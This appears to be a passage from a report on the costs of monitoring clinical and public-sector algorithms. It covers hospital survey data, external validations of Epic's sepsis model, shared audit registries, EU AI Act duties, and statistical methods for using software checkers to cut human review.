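In one of the better-documented cases, three hospitals in Taiwan used a language model to draft the notes that nurses hand over at the end of a shift. Researchers estimated that it saved 474 to 981 hours of work a month and cost 1,871 to 2,464 dollars a month to run, or at most about 5 dollars per hour saved. They did not directly measure the time spent on monitoring, but even 50 hours a month would have left most of the saving, so the missing figure probably doesn't affect whether the tool was worthwhile. It could matter for a tool that saves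 less time or serves one small ward.

Monitoring can also show that a hospital should stop using a tool. A government hospital in Southeast Asia introduced a chatbot for staff in December 2023. Departments had to update its content on top of their other work, and the hospital paid for licences, secure hosting and support. Few people used it, and other systems did much the same job, so managers shut it down in February 2025. A hospital that doesn't track use could go on paying for such a tool for years.

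In many hospitals, it is unclear who is responsible for monitoring algorithms. Wang and Wang report that researchers who interviewed 21 experts described a "responsibility vacuum", in which monitoring was fragmented and undervalued. Budgeting 250 hours for monitoring achieves little if nobody is required to do it.

The financial case for a tool often depends on numbers that a hospital can get only by monitoring it. *Prospective economic evaluation of a predictive artificial intelligence model for sepsis* calculates a hospital's annual benefit by multiplying the saving per patient by the number of patients with sepsis, the staff adoption rate and the system's accuracy. It assumes an accuracy of 0.85, in line with the developer's figures. In a pessimistic scenario, with an accuracy of 0.65, slower staff adoption and the other numbers unchanged, the total benefit over five years is about 35%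 lower. A hospital that never checks accuracy or use won't know which scenario applies to it.

Small hospitals also find the expense harder to justify, because the benefit in the formula rises with the number of patients but much of the cost doesn't. If a tool saves 10 euros per patient and costs 90,000 euros a year, including 20,000 for monitoring, the hospital needs 9,000 patients a year to break even. Without monitoring, it appears to need only 7,000, so a hospital with 8,000 patients can make the tool look profitable by not monitoring it.

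*Radiologists Urge Economic Realism in AI Adoption*, an article from the Radiological Society of North America, reports that some radiologists also think economic studies of AI largely ignore costs like integration and cybersecurity. It quotes a warning that software which is economical in a national screening programme may not be in a small private practice.

### How many hospitals test their software?

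The American Hospital Association asks US hospitals every year about their information technology. In 2024, 71% of those that answered said they used predictive AI within their electronic health records, up from 66% in 2023. This means software that estimates something about a person, such as the risk of readmission or of missing an appointment. The hospitals that used it reported the following:

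| | At least some models, 2023 | At least some models, 2024 | Most or all models, 2023 | Most or all models, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested for accuracy | 80% | 82% | 63% | 71% |
| Tested for bias | 73% | 74% | 44% | 57% |
| Evaluated or monitored after launch | not asked | 79% | not asked | 58% |

The share of hospitals that test at least one model hardly changed, but more of them now test most of what they use.

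A widely reported study led by Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota found that 61% of hospitals had evaluated their models for accuracy and 44% for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). These figures are lower than the 82% and 74% for 2024, and someone comparing them would conclude that testing had increased sharply in a year.

Both sets of numbers come from the association's surveys, but Nong and her colleagues used the one from 2023. They also seem to have counted only hospitals that evaluated most or all of their models, because their results nearly match the 63% and 44% for that group. Their results should therefore be compared with the 71% and 57% for 2024, an increase of about 10 points for accuracy and 13 for bias. Among hospitals that evaluated at least some models, the increase was only one or two points.

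These are the hospitals' own answers, and "evaluated" could mean anything from an audit like Stanford's to reading the vendor's sales material. Only about half of the hospitals responded in 2024. Of those, 15% didn't know whether they had tested for accuracy, and 21% didn't know whether they had tested for bias. These hospitals are unlikely to be acting on any test results.

The percentages also don't measure how many patients the models affect. A hospital could test nine small scheduling tools but not the model that decides which patients see a nurse, and still count as having tested most of its models.

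### Large hospitals, rich hospitals and hospital chains

Large hospitals and members of hospital chains use predictive AI much more often than others:

| Type of hospital | Share using predictive AI, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 80% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% |
| Independent | 37% |
| Part of a multihospital system | 86% |

Among hospitals that use algorithms, medium-sized and large ones and those in multihospital systems were more likely to say they had tested their models locally for accuracy and bias. Rural and critical access hospitals were less likely to say so. According to McDill, hospitals with more money and technical expertise were more likely both to have models and to evaluate them.

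We would expect all this if testing has a large fixed cost. Monitoring that costs 20,000 euros comes to 50 cents per patient at a hospital with 40,000 patients and 10 euros per patient at a hospital with 2,000. A chain may also be able to test a model once for all its hospitals.

But the surveys don't measure costs or the number of decisions, and there are other possible explanations for why large hospitals test more, including their choice of vendor. Of the hospitals that use the leading vendor of electronic health records, 90% had predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest, and its customers were also more likely to report testing. If large hospitals tend to choose this vendor, they may test more because its product makes testing easier, and a small hospital with the same product might test just as much.

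Expertise is another possible factor. Better-funded hospitals that had built their own models were more likely to evaluate them than hospitals that had bought theirs. A hospital that can build a model already has the data and staff to test it, so testing adds little cost however many decisions the model makes. Wealth could also have its own effect. A rich hospital can pay for an audit even if the cost per patient is high, while a large hospital that is losing money may cut the audit.

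The way hospitals answer may also exaggerate the differences. If a chain's head office tests a model and twenty hospitals each report the test, the survey counts one audit twenty times. On the other hand, a small hospital with two models needs only two audits to have tested all of them, while a large one with forty needs more than twenty to have tested most. It is therefore harder for large hospitals to score well, and their lead in actual auditing work is probably larger than the survey suggests.

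Researchers could test this explanation by asking hospitals of different sizes how many hours they spend monitoring each model and how many patients it covers. If the hours are similar everywhere, volume explains much of the difference in cost per patient. If small hospitals with a good data team or the leading vendor's software need far fewer hours than others of the same size, better tools and staff could lower small hospitals' costs without growth in volume.

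Until then, patients at small hospitals bear more of the risk. Nong points out that rural and other poorly funded hospitals often buy models designed for a different population. The Obermeyer study showed how a model can treat one group of patients worse without any obvious sign of error. Small hospitals may therefore need local testing more than Stanford does, but they have fewer patients over whom to spread its cost.

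## Which oversight costs can organisations share?

A small hospital has few patients over whom to spread the cost of an audit, but hundreds of other hospitals may use the same software. If one of them works out how to test it, the rest can reuse the method. Shared analysis is oversight work that someone does once and several organisations use. Let S now stand for its cost, m for the number of organisations that split it, and L for the cost of the work each still has to do itself. Each organisation then pays

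S/m + L

With S = 300,000 euros and L = 20,000 euros:

| Organisations (m) | Share of the joint work, euros | Local work, euros | Total for each, euros |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 | 20,000 | 320,000 |
| 5 | 60,000 | 20,000 | 80,000 |
| 50 | 6,000 | 20,000 | 26,000 |
| 500 | 600 | 20,000 | 20,600 |

Fifty organisations would spend 16 million euros in total if each did everything alone, compared with 1.3 million if they shared what they could. Each must still pay for its own local work however many others join, so growing from 50 to 500 members saves each one only another 5,400 euros.

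Once a group has more than 15 members, each pays more for its local work than for its share of the joint work. In a group of fifty, a tool that halved the local work would save each member 10,000 euros, while getting the joint work for free would save only 6,000.

### Which work can one organisation do for another?

In 2023, states wrongly dropped people from Medicaid because they checked eligibility for whole households instead of for each person. The states could have shared a test for this error, using an invented family whose income was too high for the parents to qualify but low enough for the child. Every state with the fault would have failed the test, and only the income limits would have needed changing from state to state. But each state still had to repair its own program, find the people it had wrongly dropped and restore their coverage.

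Most oversight tasks split in a similar way:

| Task | Can be done once | Each organisation repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Audit method | Defining an error, choosing the sample size, writing the code | Running it on its own records |
| Contracts | Drafting terms on data access and notice of updates | Negotiating and enforcing them |
| Software tests | Writing test cases for each version | Testing its own settings |
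| Local validation | Writing the protocol | Measuring accuracy, choosing a threshold |
| Staffing | Preparing training material | Finding people with the time and authority to act |
| Correction | Repairing a fault in a common product | Finding and compensating the people affected |

The GovAI Coalition, which San José, California, started in 2023, mostly shares documents. It gives US public agencies template policies, standard contract terms and a form on which vendors describe their AI systems. A town with no technology lawyer can save many hours by using these. But a clause requiring vendors to announce updates does little unless someone at the town reads the announcements and repeats the tests.

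### Epic's sepsis score in other hospitals

Local validation is the hardest of these tasks to share, and Epic's sepsis score shows why. Researchers usually report how well such a score works as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

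Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis prediction model. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for that version across 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital.

The two results differ partly because they measure different things. Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and counted it as starting when a clinician intervened, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The model therefore learned to predict when clinicians would recognise sepsis. The Michigan team used a definition closer to the one US health authorities use, and excluded scores the model gave after a clinician had intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong,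 but its definition was not the one that matters to patients.

The value of an alert system to a hospital depends on how often its alerts give staff new information. Of the 2,552 patients with sepsis in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, the sepsis prediction score identified only 183 who had not received antibiotics in time.

Michigan was not an outlier. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies with a total of 922,754 patients or hospital stays and arrived at 0.65, with very large differences between sites. Results for the second version are better:

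| Version | Where | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Epic's own tests | 0.76–0.83 |
| 1 | Michigan, 2018–2019 | 0.63 |
| 1 | Four health systems, 2023–2025 | 0.65–0.84 |
| 2 | Epic's own tests | 0.83–0.86 |
| 2 | The same four health systems | 0.82–0.92 |
| 2 | Mass General Brigham, 2024 | 0.85–0.94 |

The third row shows the risk of relying on anyone else's test, even an independent one. At one of the four health systems, the old version scored 0.84, slightly above Epic's own range. A similar hospital that took Michigan's 0.63 as its own result would have underestimated the model's performance.

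The range in the last row comes from a single set of patients and scores. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) evaluated the second version on 198,494 visits to the nine hospitals of Mass General Brigham, a Boston-area health system. They got 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three common definitions of sepsis they used.

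The mix of patients also affects the AUROC. About two-thirds of those visits were to an emergency department and ended without admission. A patient with sepsis is much easier to tell from one with a sprained ankle than from another seriously ill patient. Under the definition that gave 0.89 overall, the AUROC was only 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, so the overall figure is of little use to a hospital that wants the score for its wards.

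Local routines also affect the result. In the first hour, the second version can't give a reliable score until the laboratory has returned a blood count. Wong and colleagues therefore had to leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. With the same software, a hospital with a slow laboratory could get no useful warning for three times the share of sepsis patients that its neighbour does.

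A hospital can't tell from the AUROC alone how many alerts are false, even if the AUROC was measured on its own patients. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUROC of the four health systems, 0.92, but only 20% of flagged patients had sepsis. Oregon Health & Science University had a lower AUROC, 0.85, but 26% of flagged patients had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there.

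### Sharing the method and keeping the data

Hospitals can still share much of the work of such a study. The four health systems that Wong and colleagues studied used the same definition of sepsis and the same method of analysis. Each analysed its own records, and they combined only the results, so no patient data left any site. The analysis took four weeks. Another hospital could reuse the method and would mainly have to prepare its own data.

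Preparing data can take a lot of work. Before Mass General Brigham could use the second version, its staff had to match each of the model's inputs to the local equivalent and then train the model on about 250,000 earlier visits. Sendak, Gulamali and Balu (2024), in *Comment on “The Potential Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Health Care Spending”*, argue that hospitals customise their records systems so heavily that new sites save very little from work done elsewhere, which would make L large in the formula. A common data format would reduce L for this tool and every later one.

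Sharing can also help small hospitals that have too few patients. Two of the nine hospitals in the study by Dutta and colleagues were critical access hospitals. Together they had 102 cases of sepsis in five and a half months, enough for a usable estimate for the pair but too few to compare groups of patients. Bielick, Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Moving beyond the benchmarks*, suggest that similar hospitals pool their validation data when a condition is too rare to study at one site. However, the pooled result is an average, so it may look acceptable even if the score works well at one hospital and badly at the other.

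Bielick and colleagues also want vendors to supply ready-made tools for local validation, and they question whether hospitals that can't evaluate AI safely should use it. Supplying tools is the more practical idea. If a vendor spends 500,000 euros on a tool that saves each of 500 customers 5,000 euros of work, the total savings are five times the cost. A ban would protect patients from an untested tool, but it could also deny patients of poor hospitals a tool that works.

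### A registry for radiology software

The American College of Radiology, the US radiologists' professional body, runs a registry called Assess-AI that monitors imaging software once hospitals are using it. Members send in the software's results, the radiologists' reports without patients' names, and details such as the type of scanner. A language model reads each report and extracts the radiologist's finding, for example whether there was bleeding in the brain. The registry then calculates how often the software and the radiologist agreed at each site, and compares that rate with other sites' rates.

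According to the American College of Radiology's *Assess-AI FAQs*, the fee ranges from 1,500 dollars for practices with up to five radiologists and five locations to 12,500 dollars for those with more than 55 of each. Organisations new to the College's registries also pay a one-time fee of 500 dollars. At 100 dollars an hour, the lowest fee would cover 15 hours of a hospital's own staff time, while Stanford's audit took 115 hours.

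The fee covers only the shared part. According to *ARCH‑AI + Assess‑AI* (Coombs, Cook and Nierengarten, 2026), members still have to keep a list of their AI tools, test each one before use, connect their systems to the registry and remove patients' identities from the data. When the software and the radiologist disagree, a local reviewer opens the scan to find out why. Coombs and colleagues expect the central dashboards to reduce manual auditing over time, but they give no figures, and two of the three work for the College.

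A hospital that sees only its own numbers can't easily tell whether a fall in agreement is limited to its own site. Members can find out by comparing their results. If agreement falls at one hospital after a scanner upgrade but stays the same elsewhere, the cause is probably local. If it falls everywhere in the week of a software update, the vendor should investigate.

Pooling checks can also reveal a shared fault much sooner. Suppose fifty hospitals use the same software on 1,000 scans a week each and check ten of them at random. An update introduces a fault that affects one scan in 1,000. A hospital working alone would take 100 weeks on average to find it, and about 100 of its patients would have had a faulty result by then. If each hospital had to find the fault for itself, about 5,000 patients would be affected across all fifty. If they pool their checks, they find it after two weeks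 on average, when about 100 patients across all the hospitals have been affected. The benefit depends on someone warning the other 49 hospitals immediately, and on all of them acting on the warning.

However, Assess-AI measures how often the software agrees with radiologists, not how often it is right. If the software misses ten cases of bleeding and the radiologist, having seen its result, misses four of them too, the registry counts those four as agreement. Members whose radiologists trust the software most could therefore get the best figures. A sample of scans that radiologists read without seeing the software's result would show how large this effect is.

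The American College of Radiology's *First Practice Parameter for Imaging AI* (2026) lists twelve uses that the registry covers, from brain bleeds to breast density. It doesn't report how many sites take part or how many faults they have found, so it is too early to say whether the registry makes monitoring cheaper or better. The national dashboard also combines all vendors' products, according to the college's *Assess AI Report User Guide*, so a hospital can't use it to see which product works best.

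A registry can work without collecting the data in one place. In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues tested a federated design, in which hospitals analyse their own data and share summaries. They tracked image quality, the distribution of the software's answers and its agreement with people, and concluded that such a service is feasible. The test was a simulation, so the cost of running the service is still unknown.

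### Publishing information and doing analysis

Other groups share advice rather than measurements. The Duke Institute for Health Innovation launched the Health AI Partnership in 2021 to help US health systems adopt AI responsibly. The partnership had interviewed 85 clinical, technical and operational leaders from nearly a dozen health systems by the time Sendak and colleagues described it, and it used the interviews to work out and spread good practice. The Coalition for Health AI is a larger group of academic health systems and other organisations. *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* mentions its draft guide to assurance standards, which covers AI systems from development through use.

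Such guidance can save a hospital from designing its procedures from scratch. Its effect on costs is hard to measure because nobody knows how long each hospital would have taken without the guidance, or whether it would have written any procedures.

The Dutch and British governments run public registers in which agencies describe the algorithms they use. An entry like Amsterdam's for Smart Check lets residents and journalists find out that a system exists, and lets other cities find staff to ask about it. But each agency describes its own system, and registration doesn't involve checking that the description is accurate.

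Published information is useful as shared analysis when it saves another organisation work. An entry that gave only the sepsis score's AUROC of 0.89 would not do this, since the same scores could also have given 0.85 or 0.94. A reader would also need to know the definition of sepsis, which patients the test included, the software version, the alert threshold and the number of cases. With the code as well, another hospital could repeat the test on its own data.

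*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* proposes that hospitals publish records of this kind for important clinical AI. Each record would state the system's purpose and who is responsible for it, and summarise the local validation, differences between groups, incidents and corrections. If fifty hospitals used the same headings and definitions, a researcher could combine their results without first having to work out which figures are comparable, a task that could easily take longer than writing the entries did.

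### Who pays for work that others can use?

Suppose a validation method costs 300,000 euros to develop and would save each of fifty hospitals 20,000 euros. Together they would save a million euros, but no hospital would pay for the method alone. If 15 hospitals share the cost equally, each breaks even. Once they publish the method, the other 35 can use it for free, so every hospital would rather let others pay. This free-riding can prevent the method from being developed.

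The timing of the sepsis studies fits this explanation. Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018, and the Michigan study appeared in 2021. Epic released the second version in 2022, but the first independent test at several health systems appeared only in February 2026, when hundreds of hospitals were already using it. The analysis had taken four weeks. Hospitals first had to install the new version and collect data, which may also have contributed to the delay. Still, every hospital that used it in those years would have benefited from an earlier test, and none had much reason to pay for one on behalf of the others.

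One answer is to give the results only to those who pay. This raises money but shuts out small hospitals, even though including one more would cost almost nothing. Assess-AI partly avoids the problem because members have to send in their own data to get a report on their own software. The College also encourages hospitals to contribute to Assess-AI by making this one of the criteria for a badge it offers to radiology departments that attest to good AI practice.

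The College can't require anyone to take part in its registry. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* notes that US rules don't oblige radiology practices to monitor their software continuously. The College hopes the registry will eventually lead to legislation. While membership is voluntary, hospitals with good data teams will probably join first, so the national average may look better than the average hospital is.

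Vendors could supply much of the analysis, because they know the product and have many customers. They also have a reason to keep bad results to themselves. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* quotes the Michigan researchers' complaint about "an underbelly of confidential, non–peer-reviewed model performance documents". Five years later, Wong and colleagues cited a Microsoft Teams meeting with two people from Epic as their source for the company's own results on the second version. Some secrecy protects a real investment, but a buyer can judge a product's accuracy without seeing its code.

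Sendak and colleagues say that AI from the suppliers of hospitals' records systems often performs poorly, and they blame a market failure for hospitals' reliance on it. The first version's results support their criticism. But their institute at Duke has built its own sepsis model, which may give them an interest of their own and is a reason to want tests from people who sell neither product.

Legal liability can discourage sharing too. A hospital that publishes a serious fault in its software also creates evidence of when it knew about the fault. A group that publishes a favourable test may worry that another hospital will rely on it and then blame the group if patients are harmed. Coombs and colleagues stress that each hospital remains responsible for validating software in its own setting, so relying on another group's test offers only limited protection. Lawmakers could help by protecting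 hospitals that report faults promptly, as long as the protection doesn't cover hospitals that leave a known fault in place.

### A federal board to advise agencies

Taxpayers can also pay for the shared part, which solves the free-rider problem. In *Regulatory Monitoring in the Information Economy*, Cohen, Dvoskin and colleagues propose a US federal board with specialists in digital systems. The board would develop methods for monitoring these systems and advise other agencies. It would also collect information from companies and pass it on, and it could place supervisors inside the most important platforms.

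The proposal is about agencies that regulate companies, such as a housing regulator that suspects an online platform of showing adverts in a discriminatory way. The board could show the regulator how to send test inputs to the platform and compare the outputs, but the regulator would still have to decide what to test and whether the platform had broken housing law. Cohen and colleagues expect the other agencies to keep this specialised work, so the board would lower S/m but leave most of L. The arrangement could probably also help agencies check their own decision systems, because many of the statistical methods are the same.

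Cohen and colleagues also propose a second board to oversee the auditors of digital systems. An auditor whose client can hire someone else next year has a reason to be lenient, and if several organisations rely on one audit, a lenient auditor misleads them all. They also propose a public institute that would arrange access to company data for researchers outside government and judge companies' objections about trade secrets and privacy. They accept that such concerns can be real but suspect that companies sometimes use them as a pretext.

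If a central board chose a poor method, every agency that followed its advice would make the same mistake, whereas separate teams might notice that their results disagree. For instance, if all US hospitals had tested the first sepsis score with Epic's definition, they would all have overlooked the same problem. The board could reduce this risk by having a second team repeat its most important analyses. Even if that doubled S from 300,000 to 600,000 euros, each of fifty agencies would pay only 6,000 euros more.

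Agencies would also come to depend on the board's budget. Cohen and colleagues cite 18F, a federal team that helped agencies build digital services, as a precedent, but the government closed it in 2025. An agency that has given up its own specialists can't quickly replace a central team that is shut down.

### How the EU divides the duties

The EU's AI Act assigns much of the joint work by law. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or has it developed and supplies it under its own name, from the deployer, which uses it. For "high-risk" systems, including many that decide on public benefits, the main duties are:

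| | Provider | Deployer |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Tests the system and states its accuracy in the instructions | Makes sure that the input data it controls suit the purpose |
| Human oversight | Designs the system so that people can oversee it | Assigns trained people with the authority to do so |
| Records | Writes the technical documentation and builds in automatic logs | Keeps the logs it controls for at least six months |
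| Monitoring | Collects and analyses data on performance in use | Monitors its own use and reports serious incidents |

Public bodies that deploy such a system must usually also assess its effect on people's fundamental rights before they first use it.

The left-hand column roughly corresponds to S and the right-hand one to L. A provider that spends 300,000 euros on its duties and has fifty customers can recover the money by adding 6,000 euros to each customer's price. An agency that builds a system only for itself is both provider and deployer, so it pays the full 320,000 euros. The Act therefore makes common products cheaper relative to custom ones, even where a custom system would suit local needs better.

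A deployer can also become the provider by substantially modifying a high-risk system. This could matter for software that hospitals tune on their own patients' data, as they do with the second version of Epic's score. Changes that the provider planned for in its original assessment don't count as substantial, so a provider that plans for local tuning there can spare its customers a provider's duties. *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI* recommends that hospitals recalibrate radiology software only where the product supports it and the law permits it.

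The Act doesn't expressly require deployers to measure a system's accuracy on their own cases before they use it. An agency could follow the instructions, assign trained staff and keep its logs while relying on an accuracy figure measured elsewhere. Monitoring might later show that accuracy on its own cases differs, but only if the agency finds out which decisions were right. An agency that wants to know beforehand has to pay for local validation itself or ask for it in the contract.

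An amendment that entered into force in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as benefit decisions, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agency that agrees a five-year contract before the duties apply should ask the vendor for the documentation and performance data before signing, because it will need them during the contract and will have less bargaining power afterwards.

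## Can software check decisions more cheaply than people?

Oversight requires someone to establish which decisions were right, and staff time is usually the largest recurring cost. Software can reduce this cost in two ways. It can pick out the decisions that a person should review, or it can label many decisions as right or wrong so that an organisation needs fewer human reviews to estimate its error rate. In this section, a checker is software that does either job.

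### A daily screen for diagnosis codes

In a Korean pilot scheme, hospitals' income depends partly on the diagnoses they record. A public agency, the Health Insurance Review and Assessment Service (HIRA), reviews the codes and refuses those that don't meet its criteria. For example, it may require evidence that someone drained the fluid around a patient's lungs, even if the diagnosis was sound. The hospital learns of a refusal 9 to 18 months after the patient has left.

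Shin and Hwang (2026), in *Development and Evaluation of a Metadata-Driven Rule Repository and Daily Screening System*, describe how an 820-bed hospital now checks its codes before submitting claims. One records professional led the system's development over about six months, alongside other duties, and colleagues helped test the rules. Every night a program gathers data from 14 sources and applies 96 rules based on HIRA's criteria. On weekday mornings it emails coders a list of doubtful cases, with the relevant laboratory results and procedures.

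Between July 2025 and June 2026 the program evaluated 17,138 diagnoses or hospital stays and flagged 576 of them, two or three per working day. Coders confirmed an error in 50. They estimated that most cases took about a minute, suspected kidney injuries 5 to 10 minutes, and unusually costly stays 10 to 20, because someone has to read the whole record. This gives the following hours for the year:

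| Type of case | Flagged | Confirmed errors | Hours of review | Time per confirmed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition present on admission | 82 | 20 | 1.4 | 4 minutes |
| Acute kidney injury | 165 | 4 | 14–28 | 3.4–6.9 hours |
| Other often-refused diagnoses | 195 | 9 | 3.3 | 22 minutes |
| Unusually costly stays | 134 | 17 | 22–45 | 1.3–2.6 hours |
| Total | 576 | 50 | 41–77 | 49–92 minutes |

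Nobody timed the reviews, so the totals are rough. If the cases estimated at one minute took three, the coders spent another nine hours, but the differences between the rows are still large enough to be useful. Without the kidney-injury rule, the coders would have saved about a third of their time and missed four errors. More than half the time went on costly stays, where the program did little selecting because it sent every one to a coder.

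The hospital needed no additional budget, but the project took up a developer's time. If it took half of one person's working hours for six months, development required about 450 hours, or six to eleven times the annual review time. Development and review together would then take roughly ten hours per confirmed error in the first year. That figure will fall if the rules stay in use, though staff have to update them whenever HIRA changes its criteria.

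### Errors that the screen missed

Shin and Hwang could not assess how many errors the program missed, because HIRA had not finished its own review. The program did not flag 16,562 diagnoses and stays. If one in a thousand of these was wrong, it missed 17 errors and found three-quarters of the total. If one in a hundred was wrong, it missed 166 and found less than a quarter.

The hospital could find out by reviewing a random sample of the unflagged cases, but errors among them are probably rare, so the sample would have to be large. By the rule of three, about 3,000 reviews that found no errors would show that fewer than one in a thousand unflagged cases is wrong. At ten minutes each, those reviews would take 500 hours, several times as long as reviewing a year's flagged cases.

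HIRA's decisions will provide some of the answer at no extra cost. Shin and Hwang plan to check whether the program had flagged each case that HIRA later refuses, with first results due in December 2026. They already know of two refusals in which HIRA applied stricter standards than the rules contained at the time. But refusals probably won't reveal diagnoses that coders wrongly left out, since HIRA can refuse only what a hospital claims. A third of the hospital's stays under the scheme also fell outside the screen. The department that built the program also decided which flagged cases were errors, so even the 50 need independent confirmation.

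### Five models look at the same scan

The Korean program applies written criteria, but no list of rules can establish whether a brain scan shows bleeding. Flanders, Lakhani and colleagues noted in *RADAR (Real-time AI Data Assessment and Reporting)* (2025) that most hospitals that buy AI products for this task have no independent way to measure how well the products work. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues describe a checker from Stanford that needs no access to the product's inner workings in *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (2026).

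Their Ensemble Monitoring Model consists of five smaller models, each with a different design, that also look for bleeding. All five analyse the same scan as the product, and the monitor calculates the share that agree with it. If the product reports a bleed and four of the five models do too, agreement is 80%. The monitor uses thresholds to convert this share into increased, similar or decreased confidence in the product's answer. A radiologist who sees "decreased" can look again or ask a colleague. Unlike a product's own confidence score, this rating comes from outside the product.

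The researchers tested the monitor on nearly 3,000 scans, with one commercial product and one open-source model. When the AI reported a bleed, the monitor's alerts were worthwhile regardless of how common bleeding was among the patients. According to Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, accuracy rose by up to 38% in relative terms, with false alarms below 1%. For example, a relative rise of 38% would take accuracy from 60% to 83%. The gain depends on radiologists correcting the mistakes the monitor flags.

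When the AI reported no bleed, the benefit depended on how common bleeds were. Suppose the monitor flags 60% of missed bleeds and 5% of correct negative results:

| Per 1,000 scans with a negative result | Bleeds are common | Bleeds are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds the AI missed | 30 | 3 |
| Missed bleeds the monitor flags | 18 | 1.8 |
| False alarms | 49 | 50 |
| False alarms per missed bleed flagged | 2.7 | 28 |

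The monitor works equally well in both columns, but in the second column a radiologist has to review ten times as many healthy brain scans to find one missed bleed. In the Stanford evaluation, alerts on negative results gave a net benefit at the bleed rates typical of emergency departments. Among inpatients and outpatients, where bleeds are rarer, the false alarms outweighed the benefit.

Stanford Medicine also reports that the monitor missed a wrong answer in only 4% of cases. If this means 4% of all scans, the monitor could be missing a large share of the errors. For example, if the AI is wrong on 10% of scans, the monitor would miss four in ten of its errors.

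Setting up the monitor for another task requires scans that somebody has already labelled with the right answer. Performance levelled off after about a quarter of the training data, so a hospital may need fewer labelled scans than the researchers used. The monitor also worked less well for some sex, age and race groups, so a hospital would have to check for these differences among its own patients.

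### Using software to estimate an error rate

If an agency estimated its error rate by having software check every decision and counting those it marked as wrong, the count would include the software's false alarms and leave out the errors it missed. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method that corrects this bias using a small sample of decisions that people have also checked.

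Let f be 1 if the checker marks a decision as wrong and 0 if it doesn't, and let Y be the same for a human reviewer. The software labels N decisions, and people review a separate random sample of n, which the software labels as well. The estimated error rate is

θ = (1/N) Σ f − (1/n) Σ (f − Y)

The first term is the share of the N decisions that the checker marks as wrong. The second is the amount by which it overcounts, measured on the human sample. The 95% margin of error is

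1.96 × √(Var(f − Y)/n + Var(f)/N)

where Var is the variance. If N is very large, the second fraction nearly vanishes and the margin depends on how much the checker and the reviewers differ. The method requires a random sample, reviewers who judge correctly and a checker that was not trained on those same reviews, but the checker need not be accurate. Survey statisticians have long used the same formula for averages under the name "difference estimator". Angelopoulos and colleagues extended the idea to medians, regression coefficients and other quantities.

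Suppose a checker marks 7.7% of a million decisions as wrong. Staff review another 1,000 at random, with these results:

| | Reviewer: wrong | Reviewer: right |
|---|---|---|
| Checker: wrong | 40 | 40 |
| Checker: right | 10 | 910 |

In the sample, the checker marks 8.0% of decisions as wrong and the reviewers mark 5.0%, so the checker overcounts by 3.0 percentage points. It marks 7.7% of the full million as wrong, so the corrected estimate is 7.7 − 3.0 = 4.7%. The human reviews alone would have given 5.0%, which is higher because the sample has a slightly larger share of flagged decisions than the million, and so probably a slightly larger share of errors.

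In this example the correction does not make the estimate more precise. The margin is 1.37 points, compared with 1.35 for the human reviews alone, because this checker's many false alarms add about as much noise as its labels remove. *PPI++* (2023) solves this problem by applying only a share of the correction, which depends on how good the checker is. Here the best share is about 49%, which gives an estimate of 4.85% and a margin of 1.07 points. The agency could then reach the original margin of 1.35 points with about 630 reviews instead of 1,000.

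### At most half the reviews

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, prove that the number of human reviews a software checker can save depends on the correlation ρ between its labels and the human ones. Even with unlimited software labels, the best possible method needs 1 − ρ² times as many human reviews as the agency would need without a checker. If the checker agrees with the reviewers at least half the time, but no more often than the system is right, ρ² cannot exceed one half, so the agency still needs at least half as many reviews.

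For a system that is wrong 5% of the time and a margin of one percentage point, the numbers are:

| Checker | Errors missed per 1,000 decisions | False alarms per 1,000 | Agreement with reviewers | Human reviews needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 1,825 |
| Approves everything | 50 | 0 | 95% | 1,825 |
| The one in the example | 10 | 40 | 95% | 1,150 |
| Finds every error | 0 | 50 | 95% | 960 |
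| Much more accurate | 5 | 5 | 99% | 365 |

Three of these checkers agree with the reviewers 95% of the time, but one of the three saves no reviews. An agency therefore can't tell from a vendor's agreement rate alone how many reviews the checker will save.

The limit of one half applies to methods that are right on average and to samples in which every decision is equally likely to be selected. It also assumes that checking a decision is about as hard as making it. If the checker makes only a fraction ε as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises from a factor of 2 to a factor of 2/ε. The last checker in the table makes a fifth as many mistakes as the system, so its limit would be a factor of 10, and it achieves a factor of 5.

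Dorner and colleagues also tested this limit using language models that grade other models' answers. The possible saving was less than a factor of two, often much less, except when the strongest models judged a much weaker one. Newer models have since replaced all the models tested, but the proof concerns the relation between the checker and the system it checks, so it still applies when both improve.

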